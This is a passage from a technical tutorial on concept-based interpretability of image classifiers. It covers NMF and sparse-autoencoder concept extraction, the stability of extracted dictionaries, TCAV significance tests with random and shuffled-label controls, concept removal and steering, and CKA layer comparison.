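The number of clusters is also a choice. Ghorbani and colleagues tried affinity propagation, a clustering method that sets the number itself, and it typically produced 30 to 70 clusters. The interactive tool *ConceptExplainer* (2022) runs ACE with 10 by default. With 25 clusters, ACE sometimes split what people would consider one concept, such as the ocean, into wavy, calm and shiny water, which 10 clusters might have kept together.

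### Factorising activations

K-means puts each segment in exactly one cluster, although a segment can show both stripes and fur. Two later methods, ICE and CRAFT, avoid this with non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF). The analyst writes the activations into a matrix $A$, with one row per image region and one column per channel, and looks for two smaller matrices whose product comes close to it:

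$$A \approx UV, \qquad U \ge 0, \quad V \ge 0 .$$

Each row of $V$ is a concept vector, and each row of $U$ lists how much of each concept a region contains. The algorithm alternates between the two matrices, fixing one while it finds the best values for the other, until the error stops falling.

ICE factorises the activations at individual positions, so each concept has a heat map. Mikriukov and colleagues used these heat maps to compare detectors. *CRAFT* (2023) uses random crops of the images and averages each channel over all positions. If people find a concept hard to interpret, CRAFT can split it by repeating the factorisation in an earlier layer with the 10% of crops where the concept is strongest. It uses an earlier layer because several concepts may merge in one layer and be separate in another, which makes the choice of layer critical.

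The methods also select images differently. ACE starts from training images of a class, whereas CRAFT can use all images that the network assigns to that class, including misclassified ones. If a skin-cancer classifier labels harmless lesions malignant because there is a ruler in the photograph, CRAFT can include those photographs when extracting concepts for the malignant class, but ACE would leave them out.

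### Two factorisations that fit equally well

Suppose a layer has two channels, one for stripes and one for fur, and the analyst has three crops with the activations (2, 1), (1, 2) and (3, 3). Both of these factorisations are exact:

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\\3&3\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\\3&3\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix} .$$

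In the first factorisation, the concepts are "stripes" and "fur". In the second, they are two mixtures, which an analyst might name "zebra coat" and "tiger coat". The error is zero in both cases, so it gives no reason to prefer either. A penalty on non-zero entries in $U$ would favour the second factorisation, and the same penalty on $V$ would favour the first.

The choice affects what the analyst reports about the class. If the gradient of the class score is (2, −1), the sensitivities are 2 for stripes and −1 for fur, but 3 and 0 for the two mixtures. Only an analyst who used stripes and fur would report a concept that lowers the score.

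In general, any invertible matrix $R$ gives a second factorisation with the same product,

$$UV = (UR^{-1})(RV) ,$$

provided that neither new factor has negative entries. More varied images leave less room for such alternatives. If the analyst adds a crop with only stripes, (1, 0), and one with only fur, (0, 1), then "stripes" and "fur" become the only solution with two concepts, apart from their order and scale.

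Even when the best solution is unique, the algorithm may not find it. As *CRAFT* notes, the alternating procedure only reaches a local minimum, where neither matrix can be improved on its own, and different starting values can lead to different minima. Fixing the starting values makes the result repeatable, but doesn't show that it is the best one.

### Activations below zero

NMF needs activations without negative entries. ReLU guarantees this, but many newer networks use functions that can output negative values. SiLU, which is $x/(1+e^{-x})$, falls to about −0.28 for moderately negative inputs, and GELU falls to about −0.17. In ConvNeXt, each block applies GELU, computes another weighted sum and then adds the block's input, so its output can be far below zero.

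The simplest remedy is to set negative entries to zero. The activations (2, 0) and (2, −0.25) of two images then become identical, although later layers may process the originals differently. The analyst can test how much this matters by feeding the altered activations through the rest of the network and checking whether the predictions change. Adding a constant to every entry preserves the differences, but the factorisation then has to reproduce the added constant along with the concepts. In a layer with 2,048 channels, adding 0.28 to every entry shifts each activation by a vector of length $0.28\sqrt{2048} \approx 12.7$.

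*Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) replaced NMF with two variants that accept negative activations. Semi-NMF requires only $U$ to be non-negative, and Convex-NMF also requires each concept vector to be a weighted combination of activations.

Semi-NMF gives up some of the protection against ambiguity. In the example with the two additional crops, NMF had only one solution. If $V$ may contain negative entries, the vectors (2, −1) and (−1, 2) work as well:

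$$(1, 0) = \tfrac{2}{3}(2, -1) + \tfrac{1}{3}(-1, 2) ,$$

and swapping the two weights gives (0, 1). Concepts can now partly cancel each other, so a region is no longer simply the sum of its parts.

Fel and colleagues also found that reconstruction was poor. In DINOv2, a vision transformer, the product $UV$ reproduced 67% of the variation in the activations ($R^2$) with Semi-NMF and 55% with Convex-NMF. The negative values may not account for all of this loss, and plain NMF can't run on the same activations for comparison. Running NMF and Semi-NMF on a ReLU network would show how much the variant itself lowers $R^2$.

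Mikriukov and colleagues applied ICE to YOLOv5, whose public code uses SiLU, and to MobileNetV3, which uses a similar function in its later blocks. They describe ICE as NMF but don't mention negative values when describing their method and settings. If the software set these values to zero, the concepts reflect only part of the activations, and the missing part may differ between the detectors because SSD uses ReLU.

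### Large dictionaries with few active entries

Sparse autoencoders avoid the problem because their concept vectors can have entries of either sign. An autoencoder consists of two parts. The encoder turns an activation $a$ into a list of coefficients $z$, and the decoder multiplies these by a matrix $D$ to reconstruct the activation:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}(aW + b), \qquad \hat{a} = zD .$$

TopK keeps the $k$ largest coefficients and sets the others to zero. The rows of $D$ form the dictionary, and each row is a candidate concept. Training adjusts $W$, $b$ and $D$ to make $\hat{a}$ as close to $a$ as possible. This is again a factorisation, in which $z$ is a row of $U$ and $D$ replaces $V$, but the dictionary usually has more entries than the layer has channels. For a ConvNeXt layer with 2,048 channels, Fel and colleagues normally used 10,240 entries.

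The order of the entries is arbitrary, so Fel and colleagues have to match two dictionaries before comparing them. They scale every entry to length 1 and use the Hungarian algorithm to find the one-to-one pairing $\pi$ with the highest average cosine similarity:

$$\text{stability} = \max_{\pi} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \cos\big(D_i, D'_{\pi(i)}\big) .$$

They trained each kind of dictionary four times on the same images and changed only the seed. These are the results for dictionaries with 2,000 entries in DINOv2:

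| Method | $R^2$ | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder with a penalty on large coefficients | 83.9% | 0.710 |
| TopK sparse autoencoder | 89.5% | 0.542 |
| Sparse autoencoder with learned thresholds | 89.9% | 0.539 |
| Semi-NMF | 67.4% | 0.925 |
| Convex-NMF | 55.5% | 0.933 |
| Relaxed archetypal sparse autoencoder | 89.3% | 0.927 |

The methods with the best reconstruction were thus the least stable, except for the archetypal version in the last row. Fel and colleagues suggest that a stability of about 0.5 means, to a first approximation, that half the concepts return and half are new. But the average would be the same if every entry had a partner with a cosine similarity of 0.5, and then hardly any concept would return intact. Chance also contributes a little to the score. If DINOv2's activations have 768 dimensions, as in its base version, matching two sets of 2,000 random vectors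 would give roughly 0.1.

Fel and colleagues report that changing only 5% or 10% of the images in the dataset made the discovered concepts about as unstable as changing the seed did.

### Tying concepts to the data

Fel and colleagues suspect that ordinary autoencoders are unstable because nothing stops a dictionary entry from pointing in a direction that no real activation has. They therefore restrict each entry to a weighted average of real activations. Using all activations would take too much computation, so they first summarise them with k-means in 32,000 cluster centres. If these centres are the rows of a matrix $C$, the dictionary is

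$$D = WC + \Lambda ,$$

where $W$ is now a matrix of weights. Every row of $W$ is non-negative and adds up to 1, so $WC$ consists of weighted averages of the centres. The correction $\Lambda$ lets each entry move a short distance away from its average. Without it, the method is the archetypal sparse autoencoder, and with it, the relaxed version. In DINOv2, the relaxed version raised stability from 0.542 to 0.927 compared with the TopK autoencoder it was built on, while $R^2$ fell by only 0.2 percentage points.

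Fel and colleagues also prove a bound on how far two archetypal dictionaries can differ. If the two sets of activations differ by at most $\epsilon$ and there are $k$ dictionary entries, the bound is

$$\lVert D - D' \rVert \le \sqrt{k}\,\epsilon + 2\sqrt{k}\,\min\big(\lVert A \rVert, \lVert A' \rVert\big) .$$

The second term does not shrink when the activations are identical, because two runs may still produce different weights. With $\epsilon = 0$, the bound is $2\sqrt{k}$ times the size of the activation matrix, which allows two completely different dictionaries. The theorem therefore can't explain the high stability, and the evidence for the method is experimental.

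### Results for convolutional networks

For convolutional networks, Fel and colleagues show stability only in a chart, without figures. They do give figures for two other tests. The first, which includes ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt, looks for the dictionary entry that best matches each class's weights in the network's final layer, and averages the similarities over all classes:

| Entries in the dictionary | 512 | 4,000 | 32,000 |
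|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, TopK | 0.230 | 0.320 | 0.313 |
| ResNet-50, relaxed archetypal | 0.615 | 0.619 | 0.621 |
| ConvNeXt, TopK | 0.168 | 0.167 | 0.168 |
| ConvNeXt, relaxed archetypal | 0.117 | 0.312 | 0.558 |

The size of the archetypal dictionary has little effect in ResNet-50, but in ConvNeXt the archetypal version scores lower than TopK with 512 entries and more than three times as high with 32,000. An analyst who reused the size that worked for ResNet-50 would get a poor dictionary for ConvNeXt.

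The test probably favours dictionaries built from real activations, because a trained classifier's weights for a class tend to point towards that class's activations, as do many cluster centres. A dictionary can also match the class weights well but miss parts and textures, such as wheels or stripes.

The second test, which included ResNet-50 but not ConvNeXt, used twelve collections of artificial images. Each image combined four of 9 to 20 possible objects, such as different gems, and the dictionary had as many entries as there were possible objects. For each object, Fel and colleagues measured how accurately the best single entry indicated whether it was present. In ResNet-50, the average accuracy was 81.5% for the TopK autoencoder, 96.3% for the archetypal one and 96.0% for the relaxed version. With 20 objects, always answering "absent" would be right 80% of the time, so the TopK result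 is weak and the other two are strong.

This is the best evidence that the constraint helps find concepts in a convolutional network. However, it covers a case where the analyst knows the number of concepts in advance, and it doesn't measure whether repeated runs agree.

### Did the runs agree because they started from the same point?

*Ablating Archetypes* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) disputes the explanation for the high stability. In the published code, every archetypal run starts from the same dictionary of cluster centres, whereas each run of an ordinary autoencoder starts from a different random dictionary.

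To separate the constraint from the starting point, Brzozowski and Chung repeated the authors' public example, which uses DINOv2 activations from photographs of rabbits. The table converts their distances to the stability score used above:

| Autoencoder | Start | Stability | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary TopK | Random | 0.567 | 0.573 |
| Archetypal | Shared centres | 0.757 | 0.542 |
| Ordinary TopK | Shared centres | 0.932 | 0.570 |

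With the same start, the ordinary autoencoder was more stable than the archetypal one and had a better reconstruction. The result was similar for Pythia-160m, a small language model, where the ordinary autoencoder with shared centres had a stability of 0.888 and the archetypal one had 0.830.

The archetypal autoencoder also started from a different random point in each run. In Pythia, the average distance between two dictionaries fell from about 0.88 to 0.35 during training. For ordinary autoencoders with random starts, it fell to 0.17. In this case, the archetypal constraint therefore slowed convergence on a common solution.

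Starting every run from the same point is still useful in practice, because an analyst who repeats the extraction gets nearly the same concepts. But fixing the random seed of an ordinary autoencoder would also achieve this. Agreement between runs is evidence that the activations determine the concepts only if the runs could have produced different concepts.

Brzozowski and Chung's second objection concerns cosine similarity. If the activations have a large mean, vectors built from them point in roughly the same direction whatever they represent. In DINOv2, the cluster centres had an average cosine similarity of 0.30 with one another, and subtracting the mean activation reduced it to zero. Fel and colleagues write that they standardised the activations, which would remove this effect, but Brzozowski and Chung found no such step in the public code. It remains unclear whether the published scores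 were computed from standardised activations.

The reply covers only one class of images in one vision model and one layer of one language model, with no other settings tried, and neither model is convolutional. Its archetypal autoencoder also reached a stability of only 0.757, compared with 0.927 in the much larger original experiment. But the main criticism follows from how the runs start, so it also applies to convolutional networks if the runs there shared the same centres. A fair test on ResNet-50 would calculate new centres for each run from a different sample of images.

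### Are different dictionaries equally valid?

One could reply that unstable dictionaries are not a problem, because a network may have several correct descriptions. Rotating the axes of a map changes a point's coordinates, but both sets of coordinates are correct. The two factorisations of the striped and furry crops differ in this way.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) provides evidence for this view from language models. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues trained 96 TopK autoencoders with different seeds on one layer of GPT-2. They counted a dictionary entry as reappearing in another run if that run's dictionary had an entry with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7. About 52% of entries reappeared in nearly every run and 10% in almost none, so a moderate average can hide a large stable group and a small unstable one.

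Each unstable entry was specific to its run, but together these entries occupied a similar part of the activation space in every run. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this in an artificial dataset with 32 dimensions, where 80 concepts pointed in general directions and another 20 lay in a single plane. The autoencoders recovered the 80 almost perfectly in each run. They also recovered the plane, but represented it with different vectors each time, and an entry for it reappeared in only about a quarter of the other runs.

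In GPT-2, the shared region is much larger than a plane. By the measure Gerasimov and colleagues use, the unstable entries span about 60% of the available dimensions. A random vector would have about 60% of its squared length in a subspace of that size, so some overlap between runs would occur by chance. Gerasimov and colleagues also acknowledge that this kind of ambiguity may not explain every unstable entry.

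Where it does, the defence holds for statements about the whole region, such as "this part of the activation space affects the zebra score", but not for the claim that the network has a separate concept of "zebra coat", since another dictionary describes the same activations without one. An explanation that lists individual concepts by name usually includes the second kind of claim.

The defence also requires the dictionaries to describe the same thing. Two autoencoders with an $R^2$ of 90% may each fail to reconstruct a different tenth of the variation. If only one of them fails to reconstruct the part that contains stripes, that autoencoder's description is incomplete, even if its average reconstruction is good.

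Giving entries from two dictionaries the same name does not help if they lead to different predictions. For the crop (3, 3) and the gradient (2, −1), removing "stripes" in the first factorisation lowers the class score by 6, while removing "zebra coat" in the second lowers it by 3. Each number is correct for its own vector. But if both analysts had called their concept "stripes", at most one could be right about what happens when the stripes disappear from the image.

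A plausible name doesn't show that a dictionary entry is a concept the network learned. Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their experiment on an untrained GPT-2 with random weights. Far fewer entries reappeared across runs, but automatically written descriptions of the entries could still score highly. An analyst with a single dictionary from that network could have mistaken it for a list of learned concepts.

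## How can a failed concept extraction be detected?

An extraction can fail even if its concepts have plausible names and its vectors are accurate and repeatable. There are four main ways this can happen, and each needs its own test:

| Failure | Test | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| The concept can't be read from the layer | Accuracy on new images, compared with controls | Clearly higher accuracy than with arbitrary labels | About the same accuracy |
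| The vector isn't repeatable | New draws of images, measured by run consistency and the spread of the sensitivities | Similar vectors and sensitivities | Sensitivities that change sign between draws |
| The vector represents something else | Probe images from another source, and images of related concepts | A "striped" vector also detects striped fabrics and ignores plain fur | The vector responds to fur |
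| The network doesn't use the concept | Changing the concept in the activation or the image | The class score changes more than with unrelated directions | The score changes no more than with those |

Passing one test is weak evidence that a concept vector would pass the others. For example, a vector labelled "striped" that actually represents fur could still be accurate, repeatable and important to the zebra score.

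### The TCAV significance test

Kim and colleagues test whether a concept's TCAV scores could have arisen by chance. The test usually has four steps:

1. Train many CAVs for the concept, each with the same concept images and a new set of random images, and calculate a TCAV score with each.
2. Train many CAVs that separate one set of random images from another. Their mean TCAV score is the null score.
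3. Compare the two groups of scores with a t-test, which divides the difference between their means by its standard error.
4. Correct for the number of tests. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by that number.

Kim and colleagues typically train 500 CAVs and compare their scores with a fixed value of 0.5, while Nicolson and colleagues use random CAVs as the baseline. The two baselines should nearly agree. Swapping two random sets reverses the CAV and turns a score of 0.6 into 0.4, so the scores average 0.5 if both sets come from the same collection. An average far from 0.5 for random CAVs suggests that the sets differ systematically.

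Suppose 30 CAVs for "striped" have a mean score of 0.62 with a standard deviation of 0.10, and 30 random CAVs have a mean of 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.20. Then

$$t = \frac{0.62 - 0.50}{\sqrt{0.10^2/30 + 0.20^2/30}} = 2.9 ,$$

which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.005. This is significant at the usual threshold of 0.05. But an analyst who tests 16 concepts in eight layers runs 128 tests and would expect about six false positives at that threshold. The Bonferroni correction lowers it to 0.0004, and "striped" no longer passes.

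With 500 CAVs of each kind and the same means, $t$ would be 12, and "striped" would easily pass the t-test. Yet 0.62 is not an unusual score for a random CAV. If the random scores are roughly normally distributed, 55% of them are at least that far from 0.5. The test doesn't detect this because it compares only the means.

### Testing against shuffled labels

Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, checked how often TCAV with a t-test gives false positives. They chose concepts that seemed unrelated to the ImageNet classes they tested, pairing colours with "apron" and textures with "great white shark". In GoogLeNet, the test found a significant influence in every case, even after correction.

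They propose shuffling the concept labels of the probe images, training a CAV on the shuffled labels, and repeating this 500 times. The p-value is the share of these CAVs with a score at least as extreme as that of the CAV trained on the real labels. For "striped" above, the p-value would be about 0.55 if the scores of the shuffled CAVs varied as much as those of the random ones.

Their method, RCAV, also replaces the gradient with a step of fixed length along the CAV. The table shows the false positives for textures and sharks before correction:

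| Significance test | With TCAV's gradient | With RCAV's step |
|---|---|---|
| t-test | 100% | 93% |
| Comparison with random vectors | 80% | 40% |
| Comparison with shuffled labels | 60% | 13% |

After correction, RCAV with shuffled labels had no false positives for either class. The percentages are consistent with a total of 15 tests (three textures in five layers), so one result changes them by almost seven points. It is also not known whether GoogLeNet ignores texture when it recognises sharks. Dots may well make it less likely to predict a shark, in which case some of the "false" positives are correct.

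Comparing TCAV scores with those from shuffled labels doesn't work in the last block of ResNet-50, where every CAV has a score of 0 or 1. Every shuffled CAV is then as extreme as the real one, so no concept can pass the test. Mean sensitivity would be a better measure there. When there are many tests, 500 shuffles are also too few to reliably estimate a p-value as small as 0.0004.

Neither test can detect a wrong label. If all the striped pictures show animals, shuffling breaks the links to both fur and stripes, so a vector for fur can pass as "striped".

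### Why significance doesn't carry over to another network

Suppose a concept's influence varies randomly between training runs and is zero on average. Across networks, the difference between its mean TCAV score and the null score has a standard deviation of 0.1. With 200 concept CAVs and 200 random ones, the standard error is 0.01, as in the electrocardiogram example, so any difference above 0.02 is significant.

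About 85% of networks would exceed this limit, half of them in each direction. After a significantly positive result in one network, these are the chances for the next:

| Result in the second network | Probability |
|---|---|
| Significantly positive | 42% |
| Significantly negative | 42% |
| Not significant | 16% |

The chances would be the same if nobody had tested the first network. Using more CAVs doesn't help, because with 2,000 of each kind, 95% of networks would give a significant result, still split evenly between the two directions.

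With $m$ networks and $r$ concept CAVs in each, the variance of the average score is

$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{network}}^2}{m} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{CAV}}^2}{mr} .$$

Additional CAVs reduce only the second term. If networks hardly differ, a result from one may well hold for another, but measuring how much they differ requires retraining the network, as in the five-seed test on electrocardiograms.

### Controls with arbitrary labels

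The accuracy of a CAV should also be compared with a baseline. With 2,048 channel averages and only 100 images, a linear classifier can usually separate the training images perfectly whatever their labels. Alain and Bengio warn that such a result would be meaningless, so accuracy should be measured on new images. That accuracy still varies by chance, and with 40 test images, guessing gives 65% or more about 4% of the time. Repeating the procedure with shuffled labels shows how large this variation is for the actual images.

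Simple shuffling can miss a classifier that recognises something else about the images, such as the camera. Control tasks can reveal this. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, developed them for language models, using classifiers that read a word's part of speech from the activations. In the control task, each word gets a random part of speech, which stays the same wherever the word appears. A classifier can learn these labels only by recognising individual words. Selectivity is its accuracy with the real labels minus its accuracy with the arbitrary ones. These are results for the language model ELMo:

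| Classifier | Layer | Real labels | Arbitrary labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 1 | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Small neural network, only 10 hidden units | 1 | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |
| Linear | 2 | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

The linear classifier was almost as accurate as the neural networks but much more selective, which supports using linear classifiers for CAVs. The choice of measure also matters when comparing layers, because accuracy was higher for the first layer and selectivity was higher for the second.

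For the skin-cancer classifier, the developer could assign "ruler" or "no ruler" to each camera at random, train a concept classifier on these labels, and test it on other photographs from the same cameras. High accuracy would mean that the concept classifier can recognise cameras, which could explain success with the real labels if some cameras took most of the photographs with rulers. As a second control, the developer could shuffle the real labels among photographs from the same camera. If a concept classifier trained on the real labels does clearly better than one trained on the shuffled labels, it uses information other than which camera took the photograph.

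*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) applies both kinds of control to language models, with positions in a chain of reasoning instead of cameras. All 50 classifiers in its main analysis beat the control that shuffled labels within each position.

Low selectivity is a warning sign, but it doesn't prove that a concept can't be read from the activations. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one method reached 74.48% on a control task with arbitrary labels and so seemed the least selective, although other tests suggested the opposite. Activations can contain a word's identity, so a good result on the control task may not come from the classifier alone. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) also argues that fixed random labels create an unnatural task that rewards pure memorisation.

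### Networks that have learned nothing

Another control keeps the architecture, probe images and labels but replaces the trained weights with random ones. *What shapes feature representations?* (2020) reports that classifiers could read colour perfectly from untrained AlexNet and ResNet-50. On pictures of large letters made of small ones, classifiers using AlexNet's last convolutional layer identified both the shape and the texture with over 60% accuracy, compared with 4.3% for guessing. In ResNet-50 the figure was about 25%. The same accuracy after training could therefore reflect much more learning in ResNet-50 than in AlexNet.

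Untrained networks can even appear to have concept detectors. Baek, Song and colleagues (*Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, 2021) showed 100 AlexNets with random weights grey images of faces, hands, horns, flowers, chairs and scrambled faces. They treated each position in a channel as a separate unit, which gives 43,264 units in the last convolutional layer. On average, 250 units per network responded significantly more to faces. With a significance threshold of 0.001 and one test per unit, chance would produce only about 22.

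These units also responded to new sets of face images, and much less to scrambled faces. A classifier that used only the face units detected faces about as well as one that used the whole layer. The units became less selective for faces after training on ImageNet, so an analyst who found face units in the trained network would be wrong to assume that training had created them.

Baek and colleagues also found selective units for 39 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Classes whose images clustered more tightly in the layer had more of these units. The researchers suggest that objects with a simple layout, such as faces, stand out from other objects even after random filtering.

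### Why random filters can detect stripes

Suppose a striped image alternates between light pixels (1) and dark pixels (−1), and a plain image is 0 everywhere. A patch of two neighbouring pixels in the striped image is either (1, −1) or (−1, 1), depending on where the stripes start. The plain patch (0, 0) lies halfway between these, so no linear classifier can separate both striped patches from the plain one.

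A random filter with the weights (0.8, −0.3) gives 1.1 for one striped patch, −1.1 for the other and 0 for the plain one. ReLU turns the −1.1 into 0, so the average is 0.55 over the striped image and 0 over the plain image. A linear classifier can then tell the two images apart. Almost any random filter would work, as long as its two weights aren't equal. This fits Alain and Bengio's finding that the first ReLU in their untrained network helped the most.

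The filter would respond to dots as well, which is why related concepts are useful as controls.

If a CAV is as accurate in the untrained network as in the trained one, its accuracy is not evidence that the network learned the concept. The trained network may still use the concept, just as a network can use colour even if colour was detectable in its activations before training. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) says more generally that explanations need not be empty for an untrained network, but should change noticeably as trained weights are replaced by random ones.

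Concept discovery needs random baselines too. Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, compared ordinary sparse autoencoders with versions whose concept vectors or activation patterns were restricted to random values:

| Measure | Ordinary | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Reading labelled properties from the entries | 0.72 | 0.69 |
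| Editing the model's behaviour | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The random versions did almost as well, so these scores can't show that an autoencoder has found learned concepts. Visualisations are also unreliable evidence of learned concepts. *A Powerful Generative Model Using Random Weights for the Deep Image Representation* (2016) produced successful ones from an untrained VGG and concluded that they may reflect the architecture rather than the training.

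### Adding and removing a concept

None of these controls shows whether the network uses the concept. In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019), classifiers predicted shape from AlexNet's convolutional layers with 77.9% accuracy and texture with 65.6%, although the network itself classified images by texture more often than by shape. To test whether the network uses a concept, the analyst has to change the concept and observe the output.

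*Concept Embedding Analysis* (2022) describes how to remove a concept by making the activation perpendicular to the CAV. For an activation $a$ and a CAV $v$ of length 1, the result is

$$a' = a - (a \cdot v)\,v .$$

In the introductory example, the mean activation of the striped images was (5, 4, 2) and the CAV was (0.8, 0.6, 0). Their dot product is 6.4, so removing the whole component along the CAV gives (−0.12, 0.16, 2). The first entry is now negative, which is impossible directly after a ReLU. The mean activation of the random images also had a component of 1.4 along the CAV, so reducing it to zero removes more than the stripes. Lowering the component from 6.4 to 1.4 instead gives (1, 1, 2), the mean of the random images.

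If removing a concept from the activations has no effect on the class score, the network may not use the concept, or other channels may still contain it. A new classifier trained on the changed activations can test whether the concept can still be detected. If removal does have an effect, the CAV may have removed something else as well. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) argues that removal based on classifiers is unreliable because they almost always pick up correlated properties. Removing the direction for a related concept, such as "dotted", is a stricter comparison than removing a random direction, which will hardly affect any class in a layer with thousands of entries.

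RCAV adds a concept by taking a step along the CAV and measuring the change in the predicted probability of the class. Pfau and colleagues tested this on microscope images of lymph nodes, after training a network on a version in which cancerous tissue had higher contrast. To find out how sensitive the network really was to contrast, they changed the contrast of each image by 3% and recorded the change in the prediction. They then checked how often each method put pairs of images in the right order of sensitivity:

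| Layer of Inception-v3, from early to late | 3b | 5c | 6d | 7b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RCAV | 92% | 89% | 83% | 91% |
| TCAV | 45% | 68% | 69% | 70% |

Guessing would order 50% of pairs correctly. Pfau and colleagues attribute RCAV's advantage to its longer step, which accounts for the network's non-linearity. However, with a step a hundred times smaller, RCAV still ordered 81% of pairs correctly in layer 3b, and the prediction changed a hundred times less on average, as it would in a linear network. Part of the advantage may therefore come from measuring probabilities, as the contrast test does, while TCAV uses the class score before it is converted into a probability.

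### When a step goes too far

Large steps can cause effects that never occur with real images. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes hidden pathways, parts of a network that are inactive on natural inputs but become active after an intervention.

Suppose a stripe channel's activation $a$ ranges from 0 to 5 for real images. A later unit computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(a - 8)$, which is always 0 in that range, and adds three times the result to the zebra score. If an analyst adds 10 to an activation of 2, the unit's output becomes 4 and the zebra score rises by 12. The analyst would conclude that stripes strongly raise the score, although this pathway never contributes to the prediction for a real image.

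To avoid this, the analyst can try several step sizes and check that the changed activations stay within the range of natural ones. Pfau and colleagues recommend steps that change the predicted probability by 0.001 to 0.1, but a small change in the output doesn't guarantee that the activation is natural. *MANCE* (2026) restricts changes to directions in which natural activations vary, on the hypothesis that this preserves other concepts better.

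Editing the image avoids impossible activations, because the network computes its activations from the edited image. The developer could erase a ruler from a photograph and compare the predictions before and after. The edit may leave traces, so erasing a patch of plain skin of the same size is a useful control.

### Datasets with known answers

To check the tests themselves, researchers need networks whose use of a concept they already know. Kim and colleagues trained four networks on captioned pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers. The captions were always correct or sometimes random, depending on the network. Each network's accuracy on pictures without captions showed how much it relied on the image, and the TCAV scores matched this closely. The Elements dataset gives more control, because its concepts define the classes.

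On synthetic data with known features, Korznikov and colleagues found that three of four types of sparse autoencoder recovered only 7–9% of the features while explaining about 71% of the variance. Good reconstruction therefore doesn't guarantee that the right concepts were found, and similar failures are likely with photographs.

Success is less likely to carry over to stripes in photographs. Pfau and colleagues put artificial textures on pictures of clothing and measured how well a single direction described the resulting change in the activations. The direction captured at most 44% of the change for textures, but up to 84% for contrast in the tissue images. RCAV also did worse on the clothing, where it ordered 64% of pairs correctly. Stripes in photographs vary more than these artificial textures and often appear together with other properties, so one direction may describe them even less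 well.

Planting a known association in real photographs is a useful compromise. The developer could digitally add rulers to many malignant training images, retrain a copy of the classifier, and confirm with edited images that the copy relies on rulers. If the concept analysis misses this reliance, its failure to find that rulers influence the original classifier is little evidence that rulers have no influence there.

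### An order for the tests

The cheapest tests come first, and the later ones are hard to interpret if the earlier ones fail.

| Symptom | Likely causes | Test that separates them | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Low accuracy on new images | The layer lacks the concept, or the probe images are unsuitable | Probe-set replacement, and the same images in another network | The labels may be unreliable, or the concept may not be linear |
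| 2. High accuracy also with arbitrary labels or random weights | The classifier recognises cameras or patients, or the architecture is enough | Labels shuffled within each camera; several untrained networks | The trained network may still use the concept |
| 3. Vectors differ between runs | Too few images, or many equally good boundaries | More images; spread of the sensitivities | A repeatable vector can still point the wrong way |
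| 4. Unrelated classes also give significant scores | The t-test is too lenient, or the concept images share another property | Shuffled labels with correction; new concept images | The classes may not be truly unrelated |
| 5. The sign depends on the layer or the type of vector | Entanglement, or a different role in each layer | Pattern-based CAVs, related concepts and the layer agreement score | All layers may share the same error |
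| 6. Removing the direction has no effect | The network doesn't use the concept, or other channels still contain it | A new classifier after removal; edited images | The concept may matter only for some images |
| 7. Only large steps have an effect | A hidden pathway, or a real threshold | Steps within the natural range; edited images | Edits may leave traces |
| 8. The result changes after retraining | Chance differences between runs, or a real effect of the new version | Several training seeds for each version | A few seeds can miss rare outcomes |

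## How can concept explanations of two networks be compared?

A concept vector from one network has no meaning in another, since swapping two channels can change a cosine similarity from 1 to 0. Researchers instead compare how two networks arrange the same images, fit a linear map between their activations, match channels or concepts that respond to the same images, or train one dictionary on several networks. These methods can show that two networks represent similar things, but an explanation must also include how each network uses them.

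### One number for two layers

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) condenses the similarity of two layers into a single number. The analyst feeds the same images to both networks, puts the activations into matrices $X$ and $Y$ with one row per image, and subtracts the mean from every column. The product $XX^{\top}$ then lists how similar each pair of images is in the first network, and $YY^{\top}$ does the same for the second. CKA is the cosine similarity of these two lists:

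$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\langle XX^{\top}, YY^{\top}\rangle}{\lVert XX^{\top}\rVert\,\lVert YY^{\top}\rVert} = \frac{\lVert X^{\top}Y\rVert^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert} .$$

CKA runs from 0 to 1 and works for layers with different numbers of channels. The survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) lists it among the most widely used measures of its kind. Rotating the activations or multiplying them all by the same factor does not change CKA, but other linear transformations do, as *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) points out.

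*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) proposed CKA for comparing neural networks. The paper's main test was whether a measure can find the matching layer in a second network with the same architecture but different initial weights. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues, 2021) reports that CKA passed this test, while the older measures failed.

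A high CKA is weak evidence that two networks share any particular concept, because the channels that vary most dominate the score. Suppose a layer in one network has two uncorrelated channels, one that separates animals from objects with a variance of 10 and one that responds to stripes with a variance of 1. A second network has the same animal channel, but its stripe channel is always zero. In this simple case, CKA equals the cosine similarity of the two lists of variances, (10, 1) and (10, 0), which is 0.995.

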